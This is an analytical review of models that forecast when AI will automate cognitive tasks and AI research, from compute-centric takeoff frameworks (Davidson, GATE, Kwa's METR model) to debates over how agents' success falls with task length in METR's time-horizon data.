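The hazard per log unit of effective compute depends on how widely the subtasks' thresholds are spread, and the number of log units gained per year depends on spending and research. Automation can slow down because either number falls. Slow growth in effective compute delays every subtask, since they all depend on it, whereas in the basic model the subtasks are independent and a delay in one doesn't affect the others.

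### The gap between 20% and 100% of tasks

Davidson's 2021 model treated AGI as a single event. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), he asked how long it would take to get from AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that can do all of them. He counted AI as readily able to do a task if organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year.

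He split the problem into a distance and a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute developers need for 100% of tasks than for 20%. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but he found anything from one to eight plausible. The speed is how fast effective compute grows in the largest training run, which is

effective compute = quality of algorithms × computing per dollar × dollars spent.

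Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add. In a simple version without help from AI, Davidson estimated growth of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, later slowing to 0.4 because companies can't keep raising the fraction of the world's AI chips they use for a single training run. At an average of 0.5 a year, four orders of magnitude take eight years.

His full model adds further bottlenecks, which lengthen this to about 12 years, and then lets AI speed up research and economic growth, which shortens it to about five. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random many times, the median fell to three years, with a tenth of the results below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. The median is lower partly because the gap can't exceed the distance from today's AI to AGI, so simulations in which AGI is fairly easy to build never have a large gap.

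The framework assumes that some amount of computing power, however large, would have been enough to build AGI with the ideas of 2020. It also leaves out data, as Davidson acknowledges. If Reed is right that most kinds of work lack material for AI to practise on, AI could remain unable to do a subtask long after effective compute had passed the supposed threshold for it.

Zhu's analysis of benchmarks suggests that a single measure of progress is a reasonable approximation, but some forecasters who use one have doubts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now writes that the idea that training compute is a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

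### Thresholds with and without a limit

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the world economy, turns Davidson's gap into an explicit automation curve. The automated share stays at its starting level until effective compute reaches a threshold. It then rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute until it reaches 100%.

By default, the automated share starts at 10%, and AI can do everything at 10^36.5 effective FLOP. (A FLOP is one basic step of arithmetic in a computer.) The model's largest training run at the start of 2025 is 5 × 10^25, almost eleven orders of magnitude lower. The automated share stays flat for nearly five of these orders of magnitude, then rises by about 15 percentage points with each one that remains.

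These defaults are loose guesses. The figure for full automation comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra that drew on estimates about the human brain and evolution. *GATE* lets this figure range from 10^33 to 10^41 and describes the evidence for the size of the gap as weak.

If the trend is a straight line, each factor of ten in computing power adds the same 15 points to the share of tasks AI can do. Those points make up a growing part of what is left, so the next factor of ten automates 17% of the remaining tasks when AI can do 10% of all tasks, and 34% when it can do 55%. The hazard rises without limit as the share approaches 100%, so someone who believes in this line should expect the last tasks to be automated quickly.

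*GATE* also allows AI to do a task before training reaches the task's threshold, by using more computing power each time it runs. With the default settings, if the largest training run is ten times too small for a task, doing the task takes a hundred times as much computing power as it would with a large enough model. This is possible only if the largest training run is no more than about 300 times too small. When AI can first do a subtask, it therefore needs a very large amount of computing power to run, and that amount falls as training runs grow.

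The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by the computing power a machine needs to perform them, rather than to learn them. This ranking can differ greatly from how hard people find the tasks. Adding up a spreadsheet takes a machine very little computation, while walking over uneven ground takes a lot. The tasks are much smaller than those in O\*NET, closer to basic functions of the brain. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs only recombine these functions. Prompt engineering, for example, involves deciding what to ask for, writing it down, reading the answer and judging it. If they are right, a list of subtasks at this level would stay complete even as people invented new kinds of work, though nobody has written such a list.

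In their "business-as-usual" scenario, the thresholds follow a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. If λ describes how quickly the distribution thins out and the frontier of feasible complexity grows at a rate g a year, the share of tasks left to people shrinks at the constant rate

λ × g.

This is the constant-hazard model again, with the hazard written as the product of two numbers, one describing the tasks and the other the rate of progress. Korinek and Suh set this product at 1% a year and start with 61% of tasks automated. At that rate, reaching 99% would take about 370 years.

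Their two AGI scenarios assume that thresholds do have an upper limit, because the human brain can only do a finite amount of computation. The curve is then a straight line against the logarithm, as in *GATE*. They chose the limits so that full automation takes 20 years in one scenario and 5 in the other, which matches the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave for AGI in May 2023. Because the dates are inputs, they provide no independent evidence about when AGI will arrive.

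A fourth scenario mixes the two distributions. If half of the tasks had thresholds that AI would pass within five years and the other half had the 1% hazard, AI could do 52% of all tasks after five years. The hazard would then drop to 1% and stay there. An observer in year four would see rapid progress and have no way of telling from the curve that it was about to end. (Korinek and Suh suggest law and culture as reasons for such a tail. Under a definition based on feasibility, those reasons wouldn't count.)

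### A model with eight parameters

Thomas Kwa's model, which METR published in February 2026, applies the same idea to AI research alone. It simplifies a 33-parameter model by the AI Futures Project. Kwa spent about 15 hours on his model and describes its parameter values as educated guesses.

The automation curve is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 towards 1. Let E be effective compute, E½ the level at which AI can do half of the research tasks, and v the "automation velocity", which sets how steep the curve is. Then

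f = 1 / (1 + exp(−v × (ln E − ln E½))).

Multiplying effective compute by e^(1/v) raises the automated share from 50% to 73%. Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so this increase requires between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

The other equation describes how fast algorithms improve. Effective compute is C × S, where C is computing power and S is the efficiency of the software. L is the number of human researchers, and S′ is the yearly gain in S:

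S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β).

The term L / (1 − f) appears because people work only on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and if it does 99%, each gets a hundred times as many. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra people and computing power add to research. The exponent β represents how progress gets harder as software improves, because the easy gains come first.

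The first equation explains the link with hazard rates. Rearranging it gives the odds that a task is automatable:

f / (1 − f) = (E / E½)^v.

The hazard per log unit is then v × f, where f is the share of tasks AI can do. It is 0.5v when AI can do half of the tasks, 0.9v at 90%, and almost exactly v from 99% on. So Kwa's statement that each unit of progress automates a constant fraction of the remaining labour is nearly exact once AI can do almost all tasks, but between 50% and 90% that fraction is still growing.

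The next table shows the share of the remaining tasks that a tenfold increase in effective compute would automate under each curve. It uses the middle of Kwa's range (1/v = 2.85) and a Pareto curve with the same tail.

| Automated share so far | Straight line (*GATE* defaults) | Logistic (METR) | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 11% | 55% |
| 50% | 30% | 38% | 55% |
| 90% | all | 53% | 55% |
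| 99% | all | 55% | 55% |

Getting from 50% to 99% means raising the odds from 1 to 99, which takes ln 99 / v, or 4.6/v log units. Kwa assumes that in January 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold. Together that is 13-fold, or 2.57 log units a year. If this pace continued unchanged, the wait would be

4.6 × 1.5 / 2.57 = 2.7 years

at the fast end of the range for 1/v, and 7.5 years at the slow end. Kwa puts the automated share in January 2026 at 25% to 50%. Starting from 25% adds between eight months and almost two years.

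In the full simulation, the growth rates change over time as automation speeds up research and as other inputs slow down. The median date for automating 99% of AI research is late 2032 in the note's summary and mid-2032 in its list of results. In most simulations, research output grows 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035.

The date depends most on 1/v and β. A higher 1/v delays it because each gain in effective compute automates less, and a higher β delays it because software improves more slowly. Changing either one alone doesn't easily move the median past 2036. 1/v would have to exceed 3.6, and even a β of 0.9, near the top of its range, gives a median of only 2034. The relative importance of researchers and computing power has little effect because both grow quickly in the model.

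Kwa's thresholds are further apart than Davidson's. At the middle value of v, going from 20% to 99% of research tasks takes 7.4 orders of magnitude of effective compute, while Davidson's best guess for going from 20% to 100% of all cognitive tasks was four. But effective compute grows by 1.1 orders of magnitude a year in Kwa's model, more than twice the average rate in Davidson's simple version. At constant growth rates, the transition takes about seven years in Kwa's model and eight in Davidson's. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because it depends on how each model pairs its gap with its growth rate. Davidson's gap with Kwa's growth rate would give less than four years, and Kwa's gap with Davidson's growth rate would give about fifteen.

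### Are the assumptions conservative?

METR's note describes three of the model's assumptions as deliberately conservative:

- **Steady progress.** Measures of AI's ability don't speed up on their own, without faster growth in effective compute.
- **No full automation.** The automated share approaches 100% but never reaches it.
- **No substitution.** Extra work on one task can't make up for too little work on another, so human tasks limit the speed of research.

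Other assumptions make the forecast earlier. The model assumes that AI does automated tasks so fast that they never cause delays, and that computing power can partly replace research labour without limit. It also treats engineering and the judgement to choose good experiments as one kind of work. If judgement is much harder to automate, a single curve with one v will fit the early tasks better than the late ones.

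The second assumption comes from the shape of the logistic function, not from any particular task that AI can't do. A finite list of subtasks does get finished. If a thousand subtasks have thresholds drawn from Kwa's curve, the median time from 50% until AI can do all of them is 8.1 years, using the middle value of v and constant growth, compared with 5.1 years to reach 99%. For ten thousand subtasks, it is 10.6 years. The AI Futures Project instead uses a curve that would level off above 100%, by default at 105%, and caps it at 100%. With the same v and midpoint, its curve reaches 100% when Kwa's is at about 95%.

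Some readers of the note have argued for replacing the logistic with a power law, such as the Pareto curve, in which the share of tasks that AI can't do falls in proportion to a fixed power of effective compute. When E is large, the logistic is nearly a power law too, because its remaining share is almost exactly (E / E½)^(−v). But if AI can do half of the tasks now and both curves start from the same hazard, the hazard doubles on the way to 99% under the logistic and stays constant under the power law. Reaching 99% therefore takes 7.8/v log units under the power law instead of 4.6/v, or 8.7 years instead of 5.1 at the middle value of v.

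The readers cite METR's data on task length, which a constant failure hazard roughly fits. That fit concerns how agents fail within tasks, so it is only weak evidence about how thresholds are spread across subtasks. There isn't much direct evidence for the logistic either. Kwa chose it as the simplest function that stays between 0 and 1, and because he expects a tail of this shape.

Newer estimates suggest that the middle of Kwa's ranges may be too slow. In July, Kwa (2026) used the growth in Anthropic's code output to estimate how much more its researchers get done with AI coding agents, with a central estimate of about 2.5 times as much. In the model, this factor is 1 / (1 − f), where f is the automated share, so f would be 60%. Starting from the middle of the range in January, the model would have reached just under 50% by July. Kwa acknowledges that AI may write longer or less useful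 code, which would make his estimate too high.

Forecasters can check v against the speed of change. A forecaster at the AI Futures Project estimates that the gain from AI in coding (the speed-up factor minus one) doubles every five months. In Kwa's model that gain equals f / (1 − f), so a five-month doubling time at 13-fold growth implies a 1/v of about 1.5, at the very fast end of his range. But coding is probably the easiest part of research to automate, and the estimate relies partly on employees' reports of their own productivity.

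All of this evidence comes from the first part of the curve, so it would not show whether v is smaller for the last tasks. Going from 90% to 99% takes another 2.4/v log units, or 2.7 years at the middle value of v. If v were half as large for those tasks, this step would take 5.3 years.

### When effective compute grows more slowly

In the upper tail of Kwa's model, the yearly hazard is v multiplied by the growth rate of log effective compute. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year and v takes its middle value, the hazard is 0.90, which means AI automates 59% of the remaining tasks each year. If log effective compute grows more slowly, the hazard falls in proportion, even though no subtask has become harder.

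METR's note assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. It doubles in 2030, and the annual growth factor then falls linearly to 1.25 in 2058. The note also assumes that the number of human researchers doubles every year until 2029 and grows by 10% a year after that.

Slower growth in computing power reduces the hazard twice. It directly lowers the growth of effective compute, and it also slows software progress because researchers need computing power for experiments. To see how much this matters, one can work out the pace at which software would settle if the inputs kept growing at a fixed rate. By the second equation, software grows steadily only if

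β × g(S) = ζ × g(C) + α × (g(L) + hazard),

where g stands for the yearly growth of the logarithm of each quantity. The hazard is on the right because automation frees researchers for the remaining tasks. With every parameter at the middle of Kwa's range, the equation gives these yearly growth factors:

| Computing power | Researchers | Software | Effective compute | Remaining tasks automated per year |
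|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 2 | 4.6 | 11.9 | 58% |
| 2 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 44% |
| 1.25 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 18% |

The top row resembles the model's early years, the middle row 2030 and the bottom row 2058. Software progress takes time to slow to its new pace, so a simulation would show a more gradual slowdown than the table does.

In the median simulation, AI can do 99% of research by 2032, when computing power is still nearly doubling each year, so most of this slowdown comes too late to affect that date. The slowdown matters much more in simulations where automation takes longer. If AI can still do only 90% of research in 2040, computing power is by then growing only 1.7-fold a year, so the last tasks take longer to automate. The late dates are therefore more spread out than the early ones.

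Kwa starts from 2.6-fold growth in computing power a year, which is already slower than in earlier years. Korinek and Suh cite a 2022 finding that the computing power used for the largest AI systems had doubled about every six months over the previous decade, which is fourfold growth a year. According to METR's note, the 2.6-fold figure is consistent with Epoch AI's near-term estimates, though in July Kwa put the growth at threefold a year. If software progress stayed at fivefold, a fall from fourfold to 2.6-fold growth in computing power would reduce the hazard by about 14%.

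Growth could also run into physical limits. *GATE* assumes by default that computing per dollar can improve at most 100,000-fold with current types of chips, and software at most 10,000-fold. Together, these improvements would supply at most nine of the almost eleven orders of magnitude needed for full automation. The rest would have to come from spending about 60 times more on the largest training run, or from using more computing power each time the AI runs. If neither were possible, effective compute would never reach the highest thresholds, and the hazard for subtasks with those thresholds would fall to zero.

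## Do AI agents fail at a constant rate as a task goes on?

Growth in effective compute may determine when AI can first do a subtask, but most work consists of many subtasks in a row, and one mistake can spoil the whole result. Forecasters therefore want to predict an agent's success rate on long tasks from its success rate on short ones. The simplest way is to assume a constant failure hazard, meaning that an agent that hasn't yet failed is as likely to fail in the last minute as in the first. METR's measurements, on which most of this debate relies, roughly fit this assumption. They fit several other assumptions about as well, but those give very different predictions for long tasks and for high reliability.

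### How METR fits success against task length

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks and timed skilled professionals on most of them. Picking out the shell script among four file names takes a person three seconds, converting data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trades takes eight hours. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, or as a researcher's estimate if there were no usable timings. Each agent attempted each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure.

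For each agent, METR then looks for the best-fitting curve of the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and the slope β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so with a slope of 1 it is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1.

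Because one curve is fitted to tasks of every length, an agent's results on easy tasks affect its estimated horizon on hard ones. In March, METR (2026) recounted all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The model then had the longest horizon. Although this change only improved its record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because without failures on easy tasks the fitted curve dropped more steeply. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Across a range of other reasonable curves, the model's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2.

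### Ord's half-life

In his 2025 paper on half-lives, Ord proposed a simpler curve, which follows from treating a task as a series of small steps that must all succeed. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting through each minute, it has a 0.99^60, or 55%, chance of getting through an hour and a 30% chance of getting through two. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a half-life of one hour, meaning it succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, therefore succeeds on 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

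A constant failure rate helps explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The way a forecaster divides the work also doesn't affect the result, because an hour-long task has the same chance of success as six ten-minute tasks in a row.

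The model gives a horizon for any required success rate p:

horizon at p = half-life × ln(p) / ln(0.5).

The 80% horizon is about a third of the half-life, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about 1/69. For an agent with a one-hour half-life, these horizons are 19 minutes, 9 minutes, and 52 seconds, respectively. Ord compared the first ratio with data for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in his analysis. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which is close given how noisy the measurements are. Overall, he judged that his curve fitted about as well as METR's, with one parameter fewer.

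A constant failure rate would suggest that agents rarely recover from their mistakes. People seemed to recover more often. They succeeded about half of the time on tasks of an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant rate would have given 0.4%. (Ord's paper mistakenly gives 6.25%, which understates the gap.) Ord warned that the human curve might only reflect a mixture of more and less able people. He added in a footnote that a mixture of easier and harder tasks could distort the AI curves in the same way.

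### A hazard that seems to fall

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis that allows the hazard to change as the task goes on. If h is again the 50% horizon, the curve is

chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)^κ).

When the shape κ is 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's model. It falls over the course of the task when κ is below 1 and rises when κ is above 1. Hamilton estimated shapes between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord found this convincing because the shape was significantly below 1 for every model. Newer models had lower hazards overall, but their shapes had hardly changed.

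The next table compares the curves for an agent whose 50% horizon is one hour.

| Curve | 6-minute task | 2-hour task | 8-hour task | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 93% | 25% | 0.4% | 19 min | 52 s |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 84% | 35% | 9% | 9 min | 3 s |
| Weibull, shape 0.37 | 74% | 41% | 22% | 3 min | 0.04 s |
| METR's curve, slope 1 | 91% | 33% | 11% | 15 min | 36 s |

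A lower shape parameter makes an agent better at tasks longer than its horizon and worse at shorter ones. With the human shape parameter, success at eight times the horizon is 22%, which agrees with what METR observed at 12 hours. The last column is far outside the data, since no task takes a person 0.04 seconds.

METR's curve fitted Hamilton's data slightly better than the Weibull did, but the Weibull gave 99% horizons about twenty times shorter. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data, and he regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain. METR compared the curves by predicting results on each family of similar tasks from results on the other families. The Weibull and most versions of METR's curve did about equally well, and a version with the same slope for all models did best.

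### One hard subtask

Ord's steps are all equally risky. Jacob Hilton started from the opposite idea, that a task's hardest subtask decides whether the agent succeeds, and that longer tasks are more likely to contain a very hard one. In Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, each task draws n_T random numbers, which stand for the difficulties of its subtasks, and each AI model draws n_M numbers from the same distribution. The model succeeds if its highest number is above the task's highest. Each of the n_M + n_T numbers is equally likely to be the highest of all, so

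chance of success = n_M / (n_M + n_T).

If n_T is proportional to the task's length, this is METR's curve with a slope of exactly 1. An agent then succeeds on half of the tasks at its horizon and a third of those twice as long. Hilton could therefore explain the form of METR's curve and predict its slope. The fitted slopes for 14 AI models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, and 12 were below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's slope was 1.01, and the slope for humans was 0.56.

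Hilton suggested that errors in the task lengths had flattened the slopes. METR later estimated that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. A rough correction for these errors would lower Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR has little confidence in the size of the correction.

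Hilton's formula also gives a falling hazard even if the agent does not improve during the task. An agent that has completed the first hour of a two-hour task has a two-thirds chance of completing the rest (one third divided by one half), because getting that far is evidence that it drew a high number.

Hilton concedes that his model ignores failures at subtasks other than the hardest, just as Ord's ignores recovery from small errors. In reply, Ord welcomed the removal of a parameter but thought it odd to compare only the highest numbers. He would prefer a model in which the agent faces the subtasks one by one, each with its own chance of success drawn from some distribution. The chance of completing the whole task would be the product of these chances. If they were all equal, the model would give Ord's constant failure rate, and if one were much lower than the rest, the result would depend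 mainly on the hardest subtask. He described his own model as a null hypothesis that he expected others to beat.

In a third account, the agent always succeeds at some subtasks and always fails at others, so its success on a task depends only on which subtasks the task contains. Suppose that tasks draw their subtasks at random from a large pool and the agent can do 98% of the pool. A task with 50 subtasks then has a 36% chance (0.98^50) of containing only subtasks the agent can do, and the half-life is 34 subtasks. Across many tasks, the success rate follows Ord's exponential curve, but the agent would solve any given task either every time or never.

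This account links the failure hazard to the automated share (f) of the subtask pool. The half-life is about 0.693/(1 − f) subtasks, so raising f from 98% to 99% roughly doubles it, from 34 to 69. This assumes that subtasks are drawn independently, but the subtasks within one task usually resemble each other.

Whether an agent succeeds depends a good deal on which task it gets, and less on luck during the run than the constant-rate model implies. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at all the runs that each AI made on each of METR's tasks. In 83% of these sets of runs, either every run succeeded or every run failed. The figure would have been about 60% if the runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the AI and the task's length.

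Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI on average. If the hazard were constant and the half-life were ten minutes, an agent would instead succeed on 87% of two-minute tasks and 12.5% of 30-minute ones. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. So even in this set of software tasks, human time is an inconsistent measure of how many chances an agent has to fail.

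### Why the curve cannot settle it

Suppose that an agent has a constant hazard on every task, but its half-life is four hours on half of the tasks and 15 minutes on the others. Its success rates would be:

| Task length | Easier tasks | Harder tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% | 50% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 6% | 45% |
| 2 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% |
| 4 hours | 50% | almost 0% | 25% |

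If the failure rate were the same constant for every task, an agent that succeeded on 45% of one-hour tasks would succeed on 20% of two-hour tasks. The average here is 36%, because nearly all the successes at two hours come from the easier tasks. Anyone who fitted one curve to the averages would conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it works. The same sorting effect lowers the average automation hazard, but over years instead of task length.

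Zhao proves that any of METR's curves with a slope of 1 or less could come from such a mixture. For a slope of exactly 1, the mixture must be the gamma distribution with c = 1, which also produced the very long tail among subtasks awaiting automation. Hilton's random numbers give the same curve, but they describe a contest over a single hard subtask rather than constant hazards that differ between tasks.

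The result also covers hazards that aren't constant. Zhao assumes that the hazard has the same Weibull shape k within every task, but that some tasks have proportionally higher hazards than others. If the curve across tasks has a shape of 0.6, k could be 0.6 or higher. Hamilton's estimate therefore rules out a hazard that falls faster than that within a task, but it is compatible with one that falls more slowly, stays constant or rises. In one of Zhao's simulations, the hazard was constant within every task, but the fitted curve had a shape of 0.53.

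Measuring the same curve more precisely wouldn't distinguish the mixture from the falling hazard, since both would produce identical data. Differences between tasks of the same length also matter for high reliability. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) found that accounting for these differences changes METR's 80% horizons by about a factor of ten.

### What a second run adds

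Running an agent twice on the same task provides information that the curve lacks. If an agent succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks because it has a 50% chance on each one, both runs will succeed on a quarter of them. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, both runs will succeed on half of them.

Zhao turns this into a test for the direction of the hazard. On a task with a constant hazard λ, the chance that two runs both succeed is

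exp(−λt) × exp(−λt) = exp(−λ × 2t),

which is the chance that one run succeeds on an equally risky task twice as long. This is true for every value of λ, so it is also true of the average over tasks with different hazards. More generally, if the shape within each task is k, two runs succeed as often as one run does on tasks 2^(1/k) times as long. The factor is 2 for a constant hazard, smaller for a rising one and larger for a falling one.

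Zhao applied the test to two public releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, the factor was about 1.4 (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 1.9), which points to a rising hazard. In the main analyses, no model had an interval entirely within the range that indicates a falling hazard.

The evidence for a rising hazard is less consistent. Runs launched together might have matching results only because they share a fault, such as a broken server, so Zhao repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches. Among models with horizons of at least 100 minutes, the results favoured a rising hazard for all five in the older release and for three of the five that could be tested in the newer one. But when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually timed, the results were unclear for all ten such models in the newer release.

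A factor below 2 also doesn't have to mean that mistakes build up during a run. In the pool account, an agent solves each task always or never, so two runs succeed exactly as often as one, and the factor is 1. Under Zhao's formula, this would imply an extremely steep rise in the hazard, even though the agent just reaches something it can't do. The data are good evidence against a constant rate shared by all tasks, but they don't show what goes wrong inside a task.

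### The same steps inside a longer task

Any conclusion about what happens within a task also depends on what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as it would be if that hour's work were a separate task. METR's data can't be used to check this, because each task has only one length. If the first steps of long tasks were harder, success would fall more steeply with length, just as it would if the hazard rose later in the task. Zhao proves that if results recorded only at the end of tasks are compatible with the assumption, no statistical method can use them to detect that it is false.

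So Zhao tested it on an artificial task in which every step has a correct answer. The model receives a starting number and two lists. At each step, it multiplies the current number by the next entry in one list and adds the next entry in the other. The first 24 steps of a 48-step version are identical to the 24-step version. Each of the four experiments used 100 new tasks, with eight runs at each length, and Zhao wrote down the main analyses before collecting the data.

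In the pilot, Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs (697 of 800) when the task had 24 steps, but in 72% (573 of 800) when it had 48. The success rate was lower in the longer version for 65 of the 100 tasks, higher for 17 and the same for 18.

The second experiment found a gap of 14.0 percentage points with the pilot's settings and 12.8 with the model developers' recommended settings. With the recommended settings, the extra errors were concentrated near step 24. Among runs that were correct up to step 18, 1.8% went wrong by step 24 if the task ended at that step, compared with 13.4% if it continued to step 48.

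The third experiment was designed to find the cause. In one version, the model received lists for 48 steps but had to give only the first 24 results. The longer lists alone lowered success by 11.5 points, even though they added only 144 tokens (the units of text that a language model reads). Asking for all 48 results lowered it by another 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. A sentence telling the model to give only 24 results seemed to help by 3.3 points, so the total gap was 9.5 points. The model may have found it harder to pick the right entry from a longer list, or it may have lost its place in a longer chain of reasoning. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

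For the fourth, Zhao switched to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and to lengths of 48 and 96 steps, because the shorter tasks were too easy for it. The gap was larger, at 31.5 points. Longer lists caused about half of it, and this time asking for more results clearly mattered too. The model gave no readable answer in 69 of the 800 runs at the longer length, but a gap of at least 22.8 points would remain even if all 69 had been correct.

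These experiments recorded the first mistake in each run, so they also show directly how the hazard changes within a task. If the hazard were constant, the chance of completing all 48 steps would be the square of the chance of completing the first 24. In the pilot, average success at 48 steps was 49.5 percentage points below that square. The hazard therefore rose during at least some of the tasks, the opposite of what Hamilton's fits seemed to show for METR's tasks.

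The model failed more often on later steps because of the longer lists, its own earlier reasoning, or both, not because those steps were harder in themselves. When Zhao gave it the correct number at step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, its failure rate per six steps dropped to between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the same as in a task with only 24 steps.

Using only the final results would have exaggerated the rise. In the second experiment, with the recommended settings, the same method estimated a shape of 7.45 from final results alone and 4.20 from the steps within each run. If long software tasks also make their early steps harder, Zhao's estimates from METR's data are too high for the same reason, but nobody has yet tested whether they do. The two models tested are small, the task is artificial, and neither model was working as an agent with tools.

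A larger model shows a related effect when it answers several unrelated questions in one prompt. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) put together prompts from questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three. If its errors were independent, adding questions would make it less likely to get them all right but wouldn't lower its accuracy on each one. With ten difficult science questions in a prompt, Claude Opus 5's accuracy on each fell by about 7 points. With six questions from the whole science set, it fell by 0.9 points.

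Li and colleagues attribute the loss to models reasoning less about each question as the number of questions grows. For a typical model and set of questions, the reasoning per question shrinks roughly as the number of questions to the power −0.54, so each of ten questions gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get if asked alone. The loss is largest on questions that need long reasoning and very small on very easy ones. A given model tends to fail on the same questions when they are grouped differently, but different models mostly fail on different questions.

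This explanation doesn't fit Zhao's chains well, because Qwen3-8B wrote more per step when the chain was longer, 195 tokens instead of 144. When Zhao replaced the chain with independent sums, the model wrote slightly less per sum, as Li and colleagues would expect, and its accuracy on the first 24 fell by 3.6 points. There may well be more than one reason why work that a model can do becomes harder when there is more of it.

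### Multiplying success rates

A forecaster who had tested Qwen3-8B only on 24-step tasks would have measured a success rate of 87%. Multiplying that rate by itself gives a forecast of 76% for 48 steps, but the pilot's results imply that no more than about 22% of the runs got all 48 steps right. The forecast would have been more than three times too high, even though the two halves of the task were equally hard and the 87% was accurate.

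Multiplication can also give a forecast that is too low. In the example with easier and harder tasks, squaring the one-hour average gives a 20% success rate for two hours, but the true rate is 36%. Multiplication gives too high a forecast when longer tasks contain harder steps, and too low a forecast when some tasks are harder than others. The two errors may partly cancel, but the forecaster has no reason to expect them to be equal. Only tests on full-length tasks, or on the same steps inside tasks of different lengths, can show which is larger.

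This problem affects Demirer and colleagues' analysis of chains of steps, because their formula multiplies AI's chances of success at the separate steps. If a step becomes less reliable inside a chain, long chains save less time than the formula predicts, and people may do better to check the work partway through. Zhao's restarted tasks suggest that such a check could reduce later errors as well as catch earlier ones, because starting again from a verified result brought the failure rate back down. However, somebody had to know the correct intermediate number.

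How much repeated attempts help depends on why an agent fails. If the agent has a 50% chance on each attempt at every task at the horizon, and a person can recognise a correct answer, a second attempt raises success from 50% to 75%. If the agent always solves half of these tasks and never solves the others, a second attempt adds nothing, but an employer could hand over the first half completely. METR's unanimous runs, in which an agent either always succeeded or always failed at a task, suggest that the second case is common. In a subtask model, it is better to treat the tasks that an agent never solves as several subtasks not yet automated than as one subtask with a 50% success rate.

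The uncertainty about the curve matters most when a job requires high reliability. Assuming a constant failure rate, the earlier estimate was that an agent with a one-hour half-life would need a little over five years to reach 99% success on eight-hour subtasks. With the same growth in horizons, METR's curve with a slope of 1 gives 5.6 years, and a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 gives 7.7. All three curves give the same horizon today, and a forecaster would need many more tests on very short, easy tasks to tell them apart.

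## What do measured trends say about the date?

A success curve describes one agent at one moment. To get a date, a forecaster also needs a trend, and the calculation then takes four numbers: the current time horizon, its doubling time, the length of task that the job requires, and the success rate that it requires. If h is today's 50% horizon, H the required length and D the doubling time, the wait for 50% success is

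wait = D × log₂(H / h).

Suppose the best agent has a horizon of 40 hours, a working week, and a forecaster wants to know when agents will reach 2,000 hours, about a working year. The horizon has to grow 50-fold, which is 5.6 doublings. That takes about 20 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and about 40 months if it doubles every seven months.

If the failure hazard is constant, the 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon, so requiring 99% success instead of 50% adds 6.1 doublings. Under a Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 0.6, the ratio is about 1/1,160, which adds 10.2 doublings.

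| Success on 2,000-hour tasks | Doublings | Wait at 3.6 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.6 | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 99%, constant failure hazard | 11.8 | 3.5 years | 6.9 years |
| 99%, Weibull with shape 0.6 | 15.8 | 4.7 years | 9.2 years |

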